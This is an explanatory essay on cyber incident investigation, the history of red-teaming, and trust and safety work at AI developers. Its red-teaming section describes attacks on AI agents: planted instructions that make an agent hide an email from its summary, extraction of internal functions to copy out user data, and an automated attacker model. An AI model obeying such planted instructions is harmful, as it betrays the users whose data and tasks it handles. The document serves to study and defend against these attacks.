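Indicators help defenders detect current threats, but they don't explain why an intrusion succeeded. More than 70 experts discussed that gap at the Harvard workshop in spring 2021. People had been calling for a computer-security version of the NTSB since 1991, but nobody had built one. Knake and colleagues report that companies already exchange raw data fairly well. But nobody investigates the causes of most incidents, because victims are paying responders to remove the intruder and restore service.

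Some senior participants saw no need for a new investigator. They said the causes of major incidents were well known and were mostly neglect of basic precautions. Another participant asked why, if so, the industry had so many different security standards. One participant shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five well-known breaches. Another, who had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over one of them, replied that the paper was wrong and that the facts of the case had never become public. If specialists can't check each other's explanations of famous breaches, it is hard to be confident that the causes are well known.

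The workshop also considered the objection that attackers would read an investigator's reports. Several participants pointed out that silence helps attackers too, since they can reuse the same method against other targets. Knake and colleagues recommend publishing as widely as possible and restricting or classifying the sensitive parts. They think an investigator would need the power to compel evidence and should keep its fact-finding separate from any decision about fault. They also recommend collecting near misses, because a company has less to fear from describing an attack that one of its defences stopped. Shostack, one of the report's three authors, had earlier argued on a personal blog that the lack of data about large systems matters more than the cleverness of adversaries. These are the opinions of experienced people, but nobody has tested whether such an investigator would reduce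 successful attacks. The workshop left more than 50 research questions open.

President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board as the workshop was winding up, and the first members took their seats in February 2022. They came from government and the private sector and kept their usual jobs. The board completed three reviews:

- Log4j, a flaw in a very widely used piece of software.
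- Lapsus$, a group that broke into large companies by simple means.
- A Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023, in which the intruders took tens of thousands of messages from senior American officials' accounts.

The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. In *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Jeff Greene (2025) credits the board with this change. Greene led the team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board, so he is a sympathetic source, and the instruction to staff does not prove that Microsoft's products became safer. Still, the review shows that an investigator can publish useful findings about an attack. Its most important findings concerned Microsoft's own practices,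 which the company could correct regardless of what the attackers learned from the report.

The board was much weaker than the NTSB. Hanson (2026) explains in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that it could not issue subpoenas and depended on companies' cooperation, and that only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could assign it an incident. Unlike a crash, an intrusion may still be under way when investigators arrive, and Greene advises against starting a review before the victims have contained it.

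Greene thinks placing the board so close to CISA was perhaps its designers' biggest mistake. In late 2024 the board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, while CISA was helping the victims. Companies feared that CISA would pass on what they told it, though Greene repeatedly assured them it would not. They were more comfortable sharing embarrassing information with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA. Pilots had been just as wary of the FAA's first reporting programme until NASA took over the reports. Greene likewise wants to move the board's staff out of CISA.

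The Cyber Safety Review Board never finished its review of Salt Typhoon. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory boards (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). In May, four senators wrote to the department asking it to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a review of the board's structure first because he saw no safeguard against conflicts of interest.

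The seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the FAA and the National Security Agency all suffered outages within six days. Officials linked none of them to hackers. The board's charter covered serious harm to networks from any cause, so it could in principle have examined accidents, though it had never done so. Hanson found that the affected organisations were largely investigating themselves.

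Two bills would create a successor to the old board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a board that could issue subpoenas and study near misses, and would not assign legal fault. These provisions would correct several of the old board's weaknesses. In November, two members of the House, one from each party, proposed an investigations board inside CISA, which would keep the arrangement that Greene regrets. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

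### Reports that lawyers prefer not to have

Companies that suffer a breach also keep secrets from people who might sue them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines this through 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but attorney-client privilege protects communications through which a client gets legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer hires to help. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. After a breach, the company's lawyer therefore often hires the investigators, joins their regular calls and limits who sees their findings.

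Courts don't always accept this arrangement. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give the investigators' report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing it. Many lawyers responded by having less put in writing. Of the 23 lawyers who answered Schwarcz and colleagues' questions, none always encouraged a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterward.

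When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One investigator described the lawyers' instructions as "no adjectives, no adverbs". *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, describes a long argument over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Insurers are well placed to compare which precautions work, but one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a technical report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

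People in the trade disagree about how much harm this does. Most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to follow spoken advice. Technical investigators replied that a security manager can use a written report to win money for repairs and check progress later. They added that an attack becomes hard to reconstruct after months without a record. The investigators' argument is more convincing, especially for a company whose staff change, but both sides have a stake in the answer. The interviews can't show how common each practice is across the country. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Woods as saying that the extreme form is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less.

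Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the documents an investigation produces, whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring the company to disclose specified technical evidence. The NTSB works under a similar arrangement. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the documents alone would make it harder for customers to win compensation from a company that mishandled their data. The duty to disclose is meant to make up for this.

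### Where the contrast breaks down

Security practitioners publish far more than their reputation suggests. Anyone can read the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which has given public identifiers to more than 300,000 software flaws since 1999. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats the list as a model of standardised reporting that developers of some AI applications could copy. Makers usually get time to fix a flaw before its details are published, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Researchers also give public conference talks about breaking into products. At the 2015 Black Hat conference, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek explained how they had taken control of a moving Jeep over the mobile phone network. Its maker had recalled 1.4 million vehicles shortly before the talk.

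Companies in safety-critical industries have hidden lethal defects. General Motors sold cars whose ignition switch could slip while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew this by 2005, but the company did not start its recall until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so later investigators struggled to see why newer cars behaved differently. The company admitted to prosecutors in 2015 that it had concealed the defect from its regulator. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic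 overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

An internal inquiry at General Motors found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Training material from 2008 advised staff to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective. Car engineers had no intelligent adversary to worry about, but they learned to be as careful about what they wrote as breach investigators supervised by lawyers. Safety engineers may value openness more than security practitioners do, but aviation's record also depends on legal protection for people who report and on investigators who are independent of anyone they might criticise. Without those, fear of lawsuits can keep people in either occupation silent.

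## How did red-teaming come to mean testing a model's behaviour?

Red-teaming began as a way for armies to practise against an opponent who fights back. The term spread to computer security and then to AI, and its meaning changed each time. At an AI developer, it now usually means deliberately searching for harmful behaviour in a model, sometimes with no opponent in mind. A security practitioner and an alignment researcher can therefore agree that a model needs red-teaming before release but expect quite different work.

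### From war games to break-ins

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from this game to the Cold War, when RAND ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. Red players were useful because they wanted to win, so they looked for moves that the blue planners had not considered or had hoped nobody would make.

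After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to challenge its own thinking. An army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions behind a plan, which an officer can do with only a copy of the plan.

The National Security Agency had already applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. A modern security red team chooses an objective that a real intruder might have and pursues it by any route the client allows, such as a software flaw, a phishing email or a chat with the receptionist. It tests whether staff detect an intruder and respond well, so usually only a few managers know the exercise is under way. If the security staff knew the date, they would watch more closely than usual, and the managers would learn little about how they normally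 perform.

A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. At the car-rental firm from the earlier examples, penetration testers might get two weeks and a list of three servers. The security staff know about the test and don't block it, because the firm wants the longest possible list of weaknesses. A red team might get two months and one objective, such as copying the customer records. Suppose it gets in with a phishing email and has the records by the fourth day, but nobody notices until the thirteenth. The team may have ignored a dozen other weaknesses, but its most valuable finding is probably the nine-day delay in detection.

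Before testing starts, the testers and the client agree on rules of engagement. These rules set the scope, the type of attacker to imitate, the forbidden methods and the testers' legal protection, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues explain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025).

### From break-ins to prompts

The first red teams for AI did security work. Microsoft set one up in 2018. It looked mainly for traditional software vulnerabilities and inputs that could fool a classifier, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025).

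The meaning of "red-teaming" shifted in 2022, when researchers began to use it for finding out what a chatbot might say. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative to test questions written by hand, which are slow and expensive to produce. The researchers had one language model write questions, gave them to a DeepMind chatbot, and used a classifier trained on offensive text to detect offensive replies. In the simplest version, the question-writing model produced 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained that model by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. More than 40% of its questions then succeeded, but 78% of all its questions contained the same word, because the training had settled on one weakness.

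This kind of result means little without the number of attempts. *What is Red Teaming?*, an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the outcome as about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, but that figure apparently includes questions that drew harmless ones.

Later in 2022, Anthropic used people instead. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), it recruited 324 American crowdworkers and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers made 38,961 attacks. After each message, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic didn't define "harmful", so the workers used their own judgement. It then used their choices to train models to be less harmful.

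About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. A few reused a template with small changes because they were paid more for finishing more tasks. The models could write some code, but the researchers saw no attacks that targeted this ability.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting specialists to test GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 of them, with backgrounds that included chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses "red teaming" "informally" for this work and borrows a definition that refers to an "attacker's mindset and methods". But some of the specialists, such as those in fairness or education, were studying problems that can arise without an attacker.

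In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried, for example, to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or reveal a fake credit card number the organisers had planted. CSET notes that some experts would call this stress testing, because participants pushed a product to its limits through its normal interface and did not have to break into anything.

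Two months later the new meaning entered government policy. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It said red teams usually adopt adversarial methods, but its examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which can occur when nobody is attacking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but AI developers kept using the term in this broad sense.

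### The meanings compared

| | Penetration test | Security red team | Red-teaming a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Any competent intruder | A particular kind of intruder, with stated aims and means | Anyone who types to the model, sometimes including ordinary users |
| Scope | The systems on an agreed list | The organisation, often including its staff and buildings | Usually the model, or the chatbot built on it |
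| Do the defenders know? | Yes | Usually only a few managers | Yes, and they often run the test |
| Finding | A weakness and the steps that reproduce it | A route to the objective, and how long staff took to notice | A harmful reply, or the share of attempts that produce one |
| Fix | A software update or a changed setting | The same, plus better detection and response | More training or a filter, which makes the behaviour rarer |

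Penetration testers can usually show that they have found something, for instance by reading a protected file, but model testers have to judge whether a reply is harmful, and people disagree about that. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations. Even on a simple verdict of success or failure, agreement among the four raters was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

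Researchers now often let software decide whether an attack succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then used eight automatic judges to assess the same replies from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3. One judge counted 4.4% of Llama-2's replies and 1.9% of Llama-3's as successful attacks. Another counted 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the ranking. A human reader counted 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to separate the models.

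Some of this disagreement was about what counts as harm. For example, the judges split over an absurd fake news story about pirates, which some treated as parody. Some of it was error, as when one judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human reader was one of the paper's authors, so those labels aren't definitive either. Still, a developer who reports a success rate without naming the judge omits something that can change the result.

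Fixing a harmful reply also differs from fixing a software flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft product that processed video with an outdated component. An attacker could reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The product team fixed the flaw by installing a newer version of the component and isolating it from the network. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, testers often don't know how likely it is to work again, why it worked or which other wordings would do the same. Further training makes the reply less likely but doesn't rule it out.

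Sinha and colleagues note that security practitioners also have to work with flaws they can't remove. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general remedy, so the industry blocks known attacks and adds other defences to make new ones harder to carry out. Such flaws are the exception in conventional software but normal in language models.

### When one in 200 is a hole

If testers sent a car-rental firm's booking agent 200 messages meant to make it cancel a stranger's booking and one worked, a model tester might report a failure rate of 0.5% and be pleased if the previous version had failed 2% of the time. A security tester would report that customers can cancel strangers' bookings.

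The security tester is thinking of someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability of 0.005 of succeeding, independently of the others, then 500 attempts all fail with probability 0.995^500, or about 8%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%.

The same formula shows how much an improvement to the model would help.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 500 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
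|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10% | 63% | 92% | More than 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |

If the model is made ten times more resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. To keep that chance below 1% over 500 attempts, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 50,000. Detection also helps. If the firm blocks an attacker after 20 suspicious messages, the chance drops from 92% to about 10% with no change to the model, though an attacker who can open new accounts will get round the block. This is why a security red team cares so much about whether anyone notices the attack.

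A realistic attack success rate against a well-defended model is one in 200. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in late 2025 in which 464 people tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5% of attempts, and the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%.

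These rates are averages over many people and 41 scenarios, so they can't simply be put into the formula. If a model fails 10% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19, its average failure rate is 0.5%. Even after many attempts, an attacker given a random scenario has only about a 5% chance of success, while one who can choose the weak scenario is almost certain to succeed. The formula also ignores that real attackers learn from their failures. In the contest, however, the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant for each model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

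Testers can also miss a failure by chance. If a model fails in one of every 200 attempts on average, a tester who makes 200 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. CSET (2025), summarising a workshop with people from universities, government and companies, says more generally that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't prove that none does. Even so, people often take "we red-teamed the model" as an assurance that the model is safe.

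For ordinary users, though, the failure rate is the right thing to measure, because they aren't looking for the weak spot and won't try 500 times. If 10,000 people in distress each write once to a chatbot that answers badly one time in 200, about 50 get a bad answer, and halving the rate would spare about 25 of them. A developer also has to watch normal use to learn how often such failures happen in practice. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, suggest using red-teaming to find failures and field tests to learn how common they are.

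### What the borrowing left behind

Majumdar and colleagues believe that AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" but little of the practice. They see red-teaming as critical thinking about the whole project, and they want it to start before anything is built. A red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the product might hurt even if it works as planned, and what it must never do. The team would keep asking such questions through design, data collection, development, release and maintenance until the system is retired, so someone who only sends prompts to a finished model would miss most of this work.

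The PocketOS deletion supports part of their case, because chatting with the model would never have revealed the overly broad access token or the missing delay on deletions.

The remedy Majumdar and colleagues propose is less convincing because it would make a vague term even less precise. Much of what they describe is work that safety engineers already do under the name "hazard analysis", using well-developed methods. They also concede that security practices may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically.

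Sinha and colleagues would rather define AI red-teaming more strictly, as a branch of cyber red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported exploiting an ordinary software flaw or carrying out the preparatory stages of a security exercise, such as agreeing on rules or scanning the system for weak points. The cyber papers, in turn, reported no attacks on AI components. Attackers will take whichever route is easiest, whether through the AI component or the ordinary software.

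Sinha and colleagues also think that AI testers lack security professionals' habits of reporting flaws. They cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

Opponents reply that AI differs too much from other software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Some fear that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues have the better argument about deliberate attacks, because an intruder who steals data through an AI product uses both the model and the software around it. Their count of papers is weaker evidence about practice, since academics publish on narrow questions and Microsoft's red team has long tested both the model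 and the surrounding software. Their argument is also weaker for harms that involve no attacker, and they advise security teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists for those.

Three members of the same group had made a harsher criticism a year earlier, when Feffer and colleagues argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half made examples of the harmful behaviour public, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the risks. Some testers who had little time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce.

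The fact that the models were released is weak evidence that the red-teaming was theatre. Penetration tests rarely stop a product either, because the company fixes what the testers found and goes ahead. All six exercises also exposed behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The lack of evidence about repairs is more serious. An outsider who reads that a developer red-teamed a model and addressed the findings usually can't check how many findings there were or how much rarer the behaviour became. Feffer and colleagues also argue that employees who test a model may hesitate to recommend stopping its release, and that outside testers who would recommend it have no power to make it happen.

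### Harm without an intruder

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft defend the broad meaning. They write that their way of describing a test does not assume bad intent. For each test they record who is using the system, whether a scammer or a typical chatbot user. In one exercise, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and tallied how the model depicted the people.

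A threat model would not have led them to these tests, because there is no intruder to describe. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who did not ask for it than when someone worked hard to extract it. Perez and colleagues also show that a model may give offensive replies with little provocation. In the simplest version of their study, the questions drew thousands of offensive replies, though only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive.

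Microsoft applied the same approach to its own model Phi-4. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team spent two weeks imitating both average and adversarial users, and the developers then did further safety training to address the risky behaviours it found.

These examples make a strong case for doing the tests, but they don't show that "red-teaming" is the best name for them, and practitioners disagree about that. Most participants in CSET's workshop thought the word implied adversarial methods, but CSET notes that some testers no longer think so. The name matters when a customer or regulator relies on it. A hospital that buys a "red-teamed" chatbot might assume that someone has tried to steal patient records through it, when the testers only checked how it talks to patients.

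### Agents bring the intruder back

A person still has to act on the harmful text a chatbot writes, but an agent can act by itself, so its testers have to ask two questions from security practice, what the agent can reach and who can influence it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an exercise that needed skill in both security and testing a model's behaviour. The testers got a product to reveal the names of its internal functions, then used planted instructions to make the model write a program that called those functions and copied out private user data.

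Public contests moved in the same direction. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large contest and concludes that leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and widely broke their developers' policies. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later contest with an explicit threat model, in which the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent messages, and a planted instruction makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

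In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, which is less open to dispute than judging whether a reply is offensive. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. This is a small-scale return to the security red team's concern with whether anyone notices an attack.

The organisers also shared the results much as security practitioners share threat intelligence. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public. Government institutes in Britain and the United States received the full set. The public received 95 attacks on one open model, Qwen. None of these attacks had worked on the closed models.

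The contest still differed from a real intrusion. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out. But the participants had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind, not as an estimate of how often they happen.

By 2026 developers were automating this work too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to hijack agents. It builds on the idea of Perez and colleagues but defines an attack more strictly. OpenAI trained the attacking model alongside a varied group of defending models. In each round the attacker may change one tool's response or a few unimportant files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the attack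 works, but nothing if it breaks the limits on what a realistic intruder could change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

In scenarios from the contest, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human participants had. It also hijacked a real vending machine run by an AI model. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls its most resistant model up to that point, though it concedes that the problem is "far from solved".

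GPT-Red covers only part of what a security red team does. It sometimes sees a full record of what the defender did, which few intruders would, but it doesn't phone the help desk or look for exposed passwords. A model trained against it still fails some of the time, and a patient attacker can exploit even a low failure rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output. For the car-rental firm, this means limiting what the booking agent's token allows. If the token permits changes only to the logged-in customer's bookings, no planted instruction can make the agent use it to delete the whole database, however many times the attacker tries.

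## What do trust and safety teams do inside AI developers?

Trust and safety teams write and enforce an AI developer's rules for users. They deal with much of the misuse that neither safety engineers nor security practitioners clearly own. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to write 40 messages to a former partner who has stopped replying. The model works as designed, and nobody has broken in. The trust and safety team still has to decide whether the customer is harassing a real person or writing a novel, and what to do about the account.

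### From social media to chatbots

Trust and safety is a young profession that grew out of content moderation at online platforms. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) dates its professional association to 2020, its academic journal to 2021 and its main conference to 2022. The association estimates that more than 100,000 people do this work worldwide. Some write policy or handle cases, and others work on product and engineering teams. Many specialise in one type of harm. For example, the workshops behind *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) brought together experts on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

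AI developers have recruited people from the platforms, including Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI who used to lead threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

The recruits brought a routine with them. A developer publishes a usage policy, looks for breaches, has people review what it finds, acts against the users responsible, hears their appeals and publishes totals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of this routine for ChatGPT. The policy forbids threats, weapons development and attempts to bypass safeguards, among other things. Automated systems scan what users write and do. Some are classifiers, which sort suspicious material from ordinary material. Others use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context.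 If they find a serious breach, OpenAI closes all the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, but the user can appeal.

### Why most flags are wrong

Detection is harder than it looks because most users are innocent. Suppose one account in 10,000 is abusive. A classifier catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, 100 are abusive, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 innocent accounts. The share of flags that are right is therefore

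95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

or about one in 106. Catching more of the abusers hardly changes this, but cutting false alarms does.

| Abusive accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Correct flags per million accounts | False flags per million accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
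| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

A developer can usually reduce false alarms by making the classifier more cautious about flagging people, but the classifier then misses more abusers. At the most cautious setting in the table, it misses 40 of the 100 abusers.

Human review helps less than one might expect. Spending five minutes on each of the original 10,094 flags would take reviewers about 840 hours. If they confirm 95% of the abusive accounts they see and mistakenly confirm 1% of the innocent ones, they will ban about 90 abusers and 100 innocent customers. Teams have good reason to hear appeals, because they can be accurate at every step and still ban more innocent customers than abusers.

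Data on appeals are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. A year earlier the share was about 3%, with 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals (Anthropic, 2025). The increase might mean that Anthropic makes more mistakes or that it has become more willing to admit them. Neither percentage is an error rate, because most banned users never appeal. The totals also combine very different offences. For example, the 2026 figures can include people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

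Hash matching largely avoids the base-rate problem, since a match with a known image is rarely a coincidence. It produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026. A classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced another 2,018. American law requires companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they find it, and the centre passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a figure of 126,597 reports for the same six months. OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, so this figure isn't a count of offenders.

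### Living with some abuse

Trust and safety staff accept a managed level of abuse partly because they could stop all of it only by closing every account. They balance the abuse they miss against the customers they wrongly punish, much as banks tolerate some card fraud rather than decline every unusual purchase. This can sound like giving up to a security practitioner, who worries about the one attempt in 200 that works. Safety engineers also accept some remaining risk, but they don't expect accidents every day.

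Trust and safety teams also face a different adversary. Security teams try to keep out people who have no right to be there, while trust and safety teams deal with users whom the company let in, who agreed to its terms and who often pay it. Closing a user's account loses the company revenue and punishes a person for something they wrote. The same sentence might be a threat, a line of dialogue or a question from a frightened relative, so reviewers have to judge intent. Unlike an intruder, a banned customer can reasonably expect a chance to appeal.

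This work doesn't fit the habits of safety engineering either. Safety engineers avoid asking who deserves punishment when they write a blameless postmortem, but reviewers regularly have to decide which users deserve it.

### Threat reports

Some abusers belong to organised groups, and developers pursue these groups with methods from security practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects suspicious activity, investigates it, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves the company's safeguards and shares what it has learned. Anthropic has also used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' methods, to classify the behaviour of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity.

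OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, is a good example of such reports. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their instructions in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their nationality. They promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was about migration but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

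OpenAI names the institute, several Telegram channels and the social networks involved. It rates the campaign's impact at the lower end of the third category on a six-category scale that Nimmo devised before joining the company. But it doesn't disclose how many accounts it banned, who ran them or exactly how it found them. Withholding the detection method is ordinary security practice, but there seems to be less reason to withhold the number of accounts. The operators already know which accounts no longer work, and the number would help everyone else judge the size of the campaign. Readers can check the copied articles themselves, but they have to trust OpenAI that ChatGPT users in Russia produced the posts.

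Publishing findings is useful because each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. An AI developer may also see the internal paperwork behind posts that a social network sees only in finished form. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (October 2026) reported that operatives had used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their bosses. OpenAI checked their claims of success and found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

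Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is closer to a conventional security report. It gives the attackers code names, lists their malicious software and leaves most victims unnamed. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". Developers choose which cases to publish, so their reports can't show how common misuse is or how much of it goes undetected.

### When to call the police

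People tell chatbots things they would never post in public, so reviewing their conversations is more intrusive than moderating a social network. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information, keeps the work inside secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality. It notifies the police when a conversation suggests an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the conversations had described violent scenarios and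 that employees had discussed whether to report them.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", so the case fell below the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. The suspect had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

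Sidney Dekker's warning about hindsight applies to the reviewers, who didn't know what would happen. Outsiders who haven't seen the conversations can't say whether the reviewers should have foreseen it. The old criteria are easier to criticise because they seem to have relied on details of a plan that a dangerous person doesn't need to type, and staff could have noticed this weakness before anyone died.

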